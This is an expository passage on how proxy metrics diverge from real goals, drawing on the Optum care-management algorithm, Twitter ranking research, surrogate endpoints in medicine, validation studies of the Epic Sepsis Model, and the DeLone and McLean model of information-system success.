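| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
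| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the quantity it was trained to predict. The models differed little in predictive power, but the choice among them nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Cost was a defensible choice, since part of the program's aim was to save money, and developers across the industry predicted it too.

Doctors could have corrected the score but mostly did not. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. One reason may be that doctors see one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that, with clinical software in general, this leaves doctors unable to judge accuracy across a population.

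The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company switched to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. According to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019), two state officials wrote on October 25, 2019 to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software. They told the company to stop using it or produce evidence against the study. A federal rule from 2024 now forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. A court has since struck down parts of the rule, but the US health department, HHS, confirmed in June 2026 that it still enforces the rule's protections against racial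 discrimination.

Illness is itself only a proxy for how much such a program can help a patient, and the sickest patients are not always the ones who benefit. Sheth and colleagues tested this at clinics in Washington State in 2024. Some clinics kept ranking high-risk Medicaid patients by predicted risk, while others switched to ranking them by how much the program was likely to reduce their hospital and emergency visits. Across 9,266 patients, visits fell by 92 more per 1,000 patients per month at the clinics that switched than at the others.

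The effect is large, but there are reasons to doubt its size. Managers chose which clinics switched, rather than assigning them at random, and several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provides the care and is paid out of the savings. The program also reached only 2,845 of the patients, and the reported effect on them, 208 fewer visits, would account for only about 64 of the 92. The two groups of clinics may therefore have also differed in some other way.

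### Managers who take the measure for the goal

The 2019 study argued that cost was the wrong thing for UnitedHealth's model to predict. Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019) reported that the company responded by thanking the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost". UnitedHealth added that doctors' own knowledge should matter most, and a press statement is poor evidence of what anyone at the company believed. But people do sincerely treat a measure as if it were the goal, which accounting researchers call surrogation.

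*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) defines *surrogation* as acting as though a measure were the thing it is supposed to represent. In gaming, a manager knows that the measure no longer tracks the goal and exploits the gap, whereas a manager who surrogates no longer notices the gap. The paper draws on a psychological theory that people often answer a hard question by unknowingly answering an easier one. For example, a manager asked "Are we helping customers?" may instead answer "Has the deflection rate gone up?"

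Choi, Hecht and Tayler predicted that surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the goal it stands for, would be most common when a manager's pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common when it depended on several. Two experiments supported this. In a later paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found that people who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation. These were experiments on managerial judgment, not observations of companies with AI systems, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

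If the findings carry over, the broadband company should worry most about a support manager who arrived after the launch, had no say in why the company bought the assistant, and earns a bonus for deflection. Such a manager may have access to the repair figures but see no reason to look at them.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

Social media companies can ask unusually directly whether they are meeting their goal, because the people they claim to serve are on the platform every day. They mostly rank posts by *engagement*, meaning predicted actions such as replying, sharing or lingering. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this proxy with what users said they wanted.

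In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

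Overall, readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated them 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also picked tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and these left readers with a worse opinion of that side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. An analyst who looked only at time spent would have reported a clear success, and even the average survey rating would have hidden the problem with political tweets.

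Whether engagement failed as a measure depends on Twitter's purpose. It worked well if the company wanted people to stay longer and see more advertisements, but if the company wanted to show people what they value, engagement was a weak proxy in general and a misleading one for politics.

Milli and colleagues then reranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by the survey answers. The ten best-rated tweets were less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore also a flawed proxy, at least for anyone who wants social media to expose people to opposing views. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets removed most of this drawback.

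The study covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Reranking 20 tweets, half of which an engagement algorithm had already selected, is also weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions.

### A test from medicine

Medical researchers have a stricter standard for deciding when a proxy can replace the real outcome. They call such a proxy a *surrogate endpoint*, as when a trial measures blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. Correlation with the outcome is not enough. In Prentice's definition, a test of whether the treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture everything the treatment does to it:

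λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

Here x is the treatment, S is the history of the surrogate up to time t, and λ is the rate at which the true outcome occurs. The equation means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate history, knowing the treatment doesn't improve the forecast of the true outcome. A cancer drug that shrinks tumors but poisons the heart violates the equation, because patients with equally small tumors die at different rates depending on which drug they took.

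The broadband company can apply this test to its deflection rate, with the assistant's first month and its later state as the two "treatments". Among conversations that ended without an agent, 83% led to a repair in the first month (5,000 of 6,000) and 50% a year later (3,500 of 7,000). Deflection fails the test badly because it counts all of these conversations the same, even though the chance of a repair depended on which version of the assistant the customer used.

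An automatic line test a day after each conversation would measure repairs much better, but it might still fail as a surrogate for keeping customers. If one version of the assistant fixes the line in five minutes and another takes two hours of irritating questions, customers with equally good connections may leave at different rates. Prentice allows a surrogate to combine measurements, so the company could add repair time. But he stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may work for comparing two blood pressure drugs but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a line test might be a fair way to compare two sets of repair instructions but useless for judging a discount.

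A business metric could therefore pass Prentice's test, but only for a particular family of changes, and only after the company had collected the true outcome often enough to check. Few companies do this, although those that run many randomized experiments could check whether the versions that won on the metric in past experiments also kept more customers. Even then, Prentice has to exclude cases in which effects cancel out. For example, an update that speeds up easy repairs and slows down hard ones would change repair times without necessarily changing how many customers leave.

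### If every measure is a proxy

One could object that this criticism applies to every measure, so it seems unfair to hold it against the deflection rate. A working connection is itself a proxy for a satisfied customer, and a satisfied customer is a proxy for future revenue. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves write that no choice of measure avoids the regressional effect, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) calls some distortion unavoidable.

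Any proxy can diverge from its goal, but proxies differ in how often and how independently someone checks them against it. Optum could have compared its predictions with actual costs every night and learned nothing about illness, because both came from the same bills. Blood tests were a better check because their errors have different causes. Twitter's experiments on time spent had the same weakness, since the algorithm was partly optimizing for time spent, whereas the survey was independent of what the algorithm optimized.

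A check can be useful even if it is imperfect, like a blood test as a measure of health, or a survey answer as a measure of how someone would choose to spend an evening after careful thought. Its errors need to be unrelated to the proxy's, and nobody should be optimizing for it. For example, if a company phones 100 random customers a month and ties no bonus to their answers, its staff have little reason to distort them. If the company starts paying staff for good answers, it needs another check.

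The objection still partly holds where people cannot agree on any independent check, as with the quality of a legal judgment or a school essay. In these cases, the honest course is to make weaker claims based on the number.

### Pairing, rotating and recalibrating

A common remedy is to pair a metric with another that should get worse if people push the first too far, such as pairing deflection with repeat calls. This makes crude manipulation harder and may also reduce surrogation, given what Choi and colleagues found about pay based on several measures. The second metric helps less when it shares the first one's errors. If the website company had two scores with independent noise, each as noisy as in the first column of its table, their average would be worth 2/3 of its face value instead of 1/2. If the two scores had identical errors, the second would add nothing. Measures can easily share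 errors. In Optum's case, total cost and avoidable cost both come from bills, and the model that predicted avoidable cost still selected fewer Black patients than the one that predicted illness.

Rotating metrics or keeping them secret is meant to stop people from learning what to game. This can reduce gaming, but it does nothing about ordinary noise. Rotation also makes quiet failure much harder to detect, because a company that changes its measure every six months has no baseline for noticing a slow decline. A sensible compromise is to keep one outcome measure for years and vary which cases the auditors inspect.

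The most direct remedy is periodic recalibration, which means collecting true outcomes for a sample of cases and re-estimating what a given score is worth. When the website's noise triples, sales per call fall, and the sales manager may blame a weak market. To check, staff can also call some visitors picked at random. If those visitors are worth as much as they were last year, the market is fine and the score has deteriorated. About 300 random calls in each year would be enough if a call revealed a visitor's exact value. Actual sales are a noisier measure, so the company would need more calls.

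Recalibrating a model helps only if it is predicting the right outcome. If Optum had updated its software every year with new cost data, its cost predictions would have stayed accurate, but the bias would have remained. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) therefore proposes a "proxy audit" before deployment to check what the predicted quantity measures and for whom, followed by regular reports comparing who enrolls with who is ill.

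When people have a stake in a measure, even a good correction may not last. For 2027, the US government proposed excluding Medicare diagnoses from insurers' risk scores if they come from a chart review and are not linked to a visit. Milliman estimated that this could lower the scores by about 1.5% on average, but warned that the effect might be smaller, depending on how insurers respond.

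## Accuracy and usefulness: a hospital sepsis alert

Accuracy is the usual proxy for a predictive system's usefulness, but an accurate prediction helps only if it arrives in time to change someone's decision and the new decision leads to a better outcome. Researchers have studied the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert used in hundreds of American hospitals, at each of these stages, and how well it performed depended heavily on the stage.

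In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids seem to save lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many hospitals, released a sepsis alert in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the alert turns data from a patient's record, such as vital signs, lab results and drug orders, into a score from 0 to 100. Staff receive a warning if the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

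### How to measure an alert's accuracy

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alert at a threshold of 6 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
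| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flagged, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis whom it left alone, here 83%. A nurse who has just received an alert needs a different number, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition. It depends on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is:

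positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With a prevalence of 7%, this gives 0.0231 / 0.1812, or about 13%. The reported figure is 12%, which matches the counts in the table (843 of 6,971). The two differ slightly because the exact prevalence was 6.6%, rounded here to 7%. Staff therefore had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with 15 patients picked at random. Overall accuracy, which was 80%, is less informative because software that never raised an alert would have scored 93%.

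Sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, so researchers often report the *AUC*, or area under the curve, which covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The alert's AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

People easily misread the AUC as the share of patients a model finds. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that the alert "reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases", but the study he cites found an AUC of 0.87 and a sensitivity of 79%. The AUC also ignores prevalence, so an alert for a rare condition can have a high AUC even when most of its alarms are false.

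When most alerts are false, staff may begin to dismiss all of them, a problem clinicians call *alert fatigue*. At Michigan the alert went off in 18% of hospital stays. If staff had followed up only half of the alerts, the alerts would have led them to examine about 17% of the patients with sepsis instead of 33%.

Even a correct alert may not help. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the alert flagged, only 183 did not get antibiotics promptly, which is one such patient for every 38 alerts. Some of the others may have been treated promptly because of an alert, but many doctors probably did not need it.

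### A dispute about what counts as sepsis

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The company disputed the Michigan study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis and its onset. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers instead used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

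Both results can be correct, because they measure different things. Michigan's is closer to what a hospital wants to know. Hospitals bill in different ways, so billing codes are a noisy measure of illness. Dating the onset by doctors' actions is a worse problem, because a model can then score well by predicting what doctors are about to do. Alerts from such a model give doctors little new information, and the model cannot learn to find sepsis that they overlook.

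### When alerts rose during COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in the third week before and the third week after each system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. But alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

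Emptier wards explain only part of this. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day may have been correct, because the new patients were sicker, or they may have been false alarms caused by data drift, since Epic had built the model before anyone had COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts don't show how many of these alerts were correct. They add that even correct alerts may not have been much use, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

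Nurses noticed the extra alerts because they meant extra work. The alert's low accuracy in the previous year was much harder to notice, and researchers had to go through tens of thousands of records to measure it.

### Alerts that arrive after the doctor

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined whether the alert flagged sepsis before doctors suspected it. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then calculated the alert's performance three times, each time leaving out more of its later scores.

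| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the alert's positive predictive value is 5%, about what staff would get by picking patients at random, since 4.9% of patients had sepsis. Some news reports, including Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, gave a final figure of 53% instead. That is the AUC before blood cultures, though doctors might already have ordered antibiotics or a lactate test by then.

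The likely reason is that the model uses antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat can raise the score. Early prediction is also hard for any model because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The method may also have made Epic's model look slightly worse. The researchers used each patient's highest score, so a patient who stayed for days without sepsis or any of these orders had more chances to get a high score than a patient whose treatment began within hours. This could help to explain an AUC below 0.5, but it doesn't show that the alert works as an early warning.

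*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023 and found similar results. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis began, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Of all flagged patients, 31% had sepsis at some point during their stay, but only 8% developed it within six hours of the alert.

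Hospitals can raise the alert threshold to get fewer false alarms, but a patient's score then takes longer to reach it. TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes a comparison of Epic's model with three older scoring rules. At high thresholds, the model was more accurate than those rules, but it was less timely and missed more cases.

A warning before the official onset may also be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians were shown descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis, so an alert three hours before onset would come four hours after they wanted to start treatment.

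### Version 2, and who is in the comparison

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different type of model, trained on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Many hospitals were slow to switch. Michigan used version 1 for its alerts until November 2024, and more than 100 organizations were still using it in August 2025.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

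The improvement is real but smaller than a comparison with the 0.63 from 2021 suggests. On the same visits, version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. It probably scored higher than in 2021 because this study used a different definition of sepsis and included everyone seen in the emergency department. The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria before version 2 could give a reliable score, which it can't do in the first hour until a blood count is ready. At Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to 42%.

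Measured accuracy depends heavily on which patients are included. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.89 across 198,494 visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and patients with minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, are easy to score as low risk. Doctors need more help with the patients they admit. The AUC for the same scores also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis.

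Version 2 also seems better at detecting sepsis before doctors do. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Typical warning times before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

These results call for caution for two reasons. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics, so the test leaves out patients whose sepsis everyone missed, although an alert could help them most. The alerts were also live, so a false alarm could lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that help turn a patient into a case, making the alarm look correct. This is the reverse of the elevator example, in which acting on a correct warning made it look false. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which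 suggests that this effect was small.

### One patient or one alert

The same alerts can look good or bad depending on what researchers count. Imagine a ward of 100 patients, five of whom develop sepsis. The alert flags 20 patients, including four of the five, so its positive predictive value is 20%. Now suppose each flagged patient sets off ten alerts during the stay, for a total of 200 alerts. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within eight hours, and each of the four patients has two such alerts, then 8 of the 200, or 4%, are correct.

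*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind in 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When judged by each patient's highest score, version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 and raised six false alarms for every correct one. When the researchers checked recent scores every hour against what happened in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every correct one.

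Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method, which gives each patient one score, makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, it covers only the last eight hours before onset, so it ignores false alarms earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis often went home within a few hours, which left little time for false alarms. However, the hourly figure of 0.62 may be unusually low. Wong, Currey and colleagues also assessed individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis over the next 12 hours. Their hospitals had retrained the model, while those in Boston had not. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged results hour by hour, so their figure did not reflect the model's ability to use the fact that most sepsis begins soon after arrival.

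The time window makes a similar difference. In the four-system study, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, but only four to eight to find one who developed it at any time during the stay. The longer window is a reasonable measure if an alert puts a patient on a list that a nurse reviews each morning. If an alert interrupts a doctor and calls for immediate action, the hospital should judge it by the shorter window and count every interruption.

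Hospitals often respond to alert fatigue by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often set off false alarms early on, and the mute silences the later, correct alert.

### Whether patients do better

These accuracy figures cannot show whether an alert helps patients. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that version 1 led to faster antibiotics in the emergency department in a randomized trial at MetroHealth. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no such improvement. The way a hospital uses the alert may explain the difference. At MetroHealth, it also went to pharmacists, who could help get the drug to the patient sooner. An alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might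 still save time this way, so poor accuracy before the first order does not prove the alert useless.

Evidence about deaths is weaker. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alert was introduced. The study identified patients by billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases. For example, if 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, mortality is 20%. If the hospital then also records 50 mild cases, one of which is fatal, mortality falls to 14% even though no lives were saved.

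*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports that 1.21% of all inpatients at one health system died in the four months after Epic's alert went live, a third fewer than the 1.82% that a model trained on earlier data had predicted. Since sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, the alert would have had to prevent almost all deaths involving sepsis to produce this result by itself. It is more likely that the patients or their care had changed in other ways.

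The best-known evidence for a sepsis alert concerns a different system, TREWS, from Johns Hopkins University. Scientific American reported that about 2,000 clinicians at five sites used it in more than 760,000 encounters with patients, over 17,000 of whom developed sepsis. TREWS prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. In 2022, Adams and colleagues compared patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours to those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours.

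This is better evidence than an AUC because it concerns deaths. But every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it is stronger evidence about responding quickly than about having the system at all. The researchers also didn't assign prompt responses at random. On a well-staffed shift, nurses and doctors answer alerts quickly and probably do everything else faster too, so patients might do better even if the alerts contained no new information. Clinicians may also be slower to confirm sepsis in patients with confusing symptoms, who are harder to treat. If clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, however, the comparison could understate the benefit of a quick response. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the records.

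Mirugwe credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and doctors who helped design it. That is plausible, but he acknowledges that TREWS and Epic's alert also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them. HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* describes another encouraging case, the COMPOSER system at two emergency departments in San Diego. Sepsis mortality there was 1.9 percentage points lower after its introduction, but this too was a before-and-after comparison.

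### Drift or a weak start

At Michigan, version 1 seems to have been weak from the beginning. Epic released it in 2018, and the AUC of 0.63 is for patients treated from that December onwards. The rise in alerts during COVID-19 shows that something changed later, but nobody knows whether the alert became less accurate.

Differences between hospitals are not drift either, but they can help predict it. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which version 1 of the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The model might therefore perform worse at a hospital after it opens a large cancer ward.

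The most direct evidence of drift comes from imitations of the model. Epic's model is secret, so Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, built new ones from its published list of inputs. They trained these models on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. By 2017–2019, the AUC of a neural network had fallen from 0.73 to 0.53. Much of the drop occurred because the hospital adopted new diagnosis codes in 2015, which the network had never seen. Without diagnosis codes, its AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

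But version 1 was a logistic regression, a simpler kind of model. The researchers' own logistic regression fell less, from 0.71 to 0.63, and removing the codes barely changed the decline. Version 1 may therefore have drifted too, but probably less than the neural network and for other reasons. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in version 2, but they followed it for less than six months.

A hospital that uses the vendor's figure as its baseline can easily mistake an alert that was always weak for one that has deteriorated. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review that combined outside studies and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis alert, below Epic's own results. Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its older models. A hospital that bought version 1 expecting an AUC of about 0.8, and measured 0.65 three years later,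 might conclude that the alert had deteriorated and ask for it to be retrained. A baseline from the hospital's own first year would prevent this mistake, if both measurements used the same definition of sepsis, kinds of patients and time window.

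## Use and user satisfaction as evidence of success

A hospital has to go through thousands of patient records to find out how well its sepsis alert works. It takes much less effort to measure how much people use a system, or to gather *user satisfaction*, meaning users' own evaluation of it, through surveys, ratings or feedback buttons. Many organizations judge their software by one or both. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about what these measures prove, and much of the argument has been about a single model.

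### DeLone and McLean's model

DeLone and McLean (1992) reviewed a decade of research on information systems and sorted the many measures of success they found into six dimensions. They started from a theory of communication that covers how accurately a system transmits a message, whether the message conveys the intended meaning, and how it affects the recipient.

| Dimension | What it covers | In the broadband company |
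|---|---|---|
| System quality | Reliability, speed, ease of use | The assistant answers promptly and does not crash |
| Information quality | Accuracy, relevance, timeliness | Its instructions fit the customer's router |
| Use | How much people use the system, and how | 10,000 conversations a month |
| User satisfaction | What users think of it | Ratings at the end of a conversation |
| Individual impact | Effects on the people who use it | A customer's connection works again |
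| Organizational impact | Effects on the organization | Fewer customers leave |

Their diagram shows the two kinds of quality influencing use and satisfaction, which also influence each other. It then shows use and satisfaction affecting individuals and, through them, the organization.

In *The DeLone and McLean Model of Information Systems Success*, DeLone and McLean (2003) revised the diagram by adding service quality (the quality of the support users get from technical staff) and the intention to use a system. They also merged the two kinds of impact into *net benefits*, the good effects of a system on people and organizations minus the bad ones, and drew arrows from net benefits back to use and satisfaction. DeLone and McLean (2016) explain in *Information Systems Success Measurement* that people use and like a system more if it has helped them, and less if it has not. They later added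 arrows from use and satisfaction back to quality, because people who use a system discover its problems and ask for changes.

If all this feedback worked, quiet failure would never last long. A system that stopped helping would lose users, the remaining users would complain, and someone would fix it. None of this happened at the broadband company. Customers with a dead connection had no other way to get help, and those who gave up didn't ask for improvements. Use and satisfaction are therefore informative only to the extent that the feedback is reliable, which a manager has to check for each system.

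DeLone and McLean wanted researchers to measure all six dimensions of their model, or at least control for them, and never claimed that use alone proves success. Their idea of use includes whether people use a system appropriately and for what purpose, which is much harder to measure than hours or logins. The model became a standard in the field, and *Measuring information systems success* (Petter, DeLone and McLean, 2008) drew on 90 empirical studies.

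### Seddon's objection to counting use

In *A Respecification and Extension of the DeLone and McLean Model*, Seddon (1997) argued that the model fails to distinguish three meanings of "use": a proxy for the benefits people get from a system, a behavior that researchers try to predict, and an event that must happen before any benefit can follow. Only the first is a measure of success, and Seddon thought it worked only when people use similar systems voluntarily and with similar skill.

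Seddon illustrated the last meaning with malaria. People catch malaria from mosquito bites, but most bites do not cause it. Similarly, nobody benefits from a system that nobody uses, but people can use a system all day without benefiting. An observation from 1975 that unused systems are failures had led many researchers to assume that heavily used systems are successes, which does not follow. He pointed to 27 studies in DeLone and McLean's review that had measured use by hours, frequency or extent.

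For some systems, more use is a bad sign. If an insurer buys software to help investigators check claims faster, and a typical check goes from 20 minutes to 30, the logged time spent using the software rises by 50% for the same number of claims.

When use is mandatory, usage figures reflect the decision of whoever required it. Seddon notes that senior managers' expectations then determine use, whatever the employees think. Factory workers at Beta, the consumer-goods company with the new time-recording system, entered their hours because their pay depended on it. Customers of the broadband company cannot reach an agent without going through the assistant, so its 10,000 conversations a month measure how often connections break, and a bad storm would raise the number. Seddon allows that mandatory use still shows that the person in charge expects the system to be worth keeping. But a manager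 who requires a system and then defends it by its usage is citing their own decision as evidence.

Voluntary use is more informative. Someone who keeps choosing a system presumably believes it is worth the effort, though they may be mistaken and are judging it by their own goals. A decline in use is hard to interpret, because people choose systems based on what they expect from them in future. Seddon gives the example of someone who liked an old word processor but replaced it with one they expected to be better.

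DeLone and McLean added "intention to use" to their model partly in response to Seddon. They rejected his broader complaint that their diagram mixes a sequence of events with causes, and said the mixture gave richer insights. That may be true for researchers who measure every dimension, but Seddon's warning matters more for a manager who has only a usage chart, because the chart looks the same whichever kind of use it shows.

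### How researchers measure satisfaction

Seddon thought more highly of satisfaction, which he considered probably the closest of his measures to net benefits. He reasoned that people weigh costs as well as usefulness when they decide how satisfied they are. An outdated, inexpensive machine, for instance, can be good enough for typing letters and still leave its owner dissatisfied.

Bailey and Pearson published one of the first widely used questionnaires in 1983. In the same year, Ives, Olson and Baroudi recommended a 13-item version with two rating scales per item, as *A Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the User Information Satisfaction Instrument* recounts. Doll and Torkzadeh's 1988 questionnaire concerns a single application, so it is more suitable for judging one system. It covers the content, accuracy, format and timeliness of the information, and how easy the system is to use.

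None of the five scales measures a real-world outcome. The broadband assistant would score well on format, timeliness and ease of use because it answers immediately in clear English. Customers with the new router would presumably give it low marks for accuracy, but averaging all five scales would partly hide this. Many AI products use a thumbs-up button instead of a questionnaire, which does not separate the five scales at all.

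By 1990, satisfaction had been central to behavioral research on information systems for nearly two decades, and companies had often used it as a proxy for effectiveness. In a critique published that year, *A Theoretical Assessment of the User-Satisfaction Construct in Information Systems Research*, Nancy Melone argued that satisfaction is essentially what psychologists call an attitude, and that an attitude may serve a person in ways other than evaluating a system. The Indonesian furniture maker who was proud of his useless web catalogue is a good example, since his satisfaction had more to do with his business card than with orders.

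According to Gelderman's *The relation between user satisfaction, usage of information systems and performance* (1998), Melone also doubted that users necessarily have an opinion of a system before someone asks for it. An opinion formed while filling in a questionnaire is likely to be unstable, and the wording of the question can easily affect it. Gelderman accepted that this could make answers less reliable, but thought satisfaction could still be a useful measure if it reflected how well a system met managers' need for information.

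### How well satisfaction tracks results

Gelderman tested this with a questionnaire sent to 1,024 Dutch managers, information managers and controllers, of whom 170 gave usable answers. Among the roughly 100 who rated a system, satisfaction correlated at 0.44 with their unit's performance and at 0.33 with its revenue and profit. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no such relation.) The correlations for hours and frequency of use ranged from −0.08 to 0.17, and none was statistically significant. He concluded that satisfaction was the better measure of success for systems that support managers. For public websites, which people are free to use or not, he thought use might still be the best measure.

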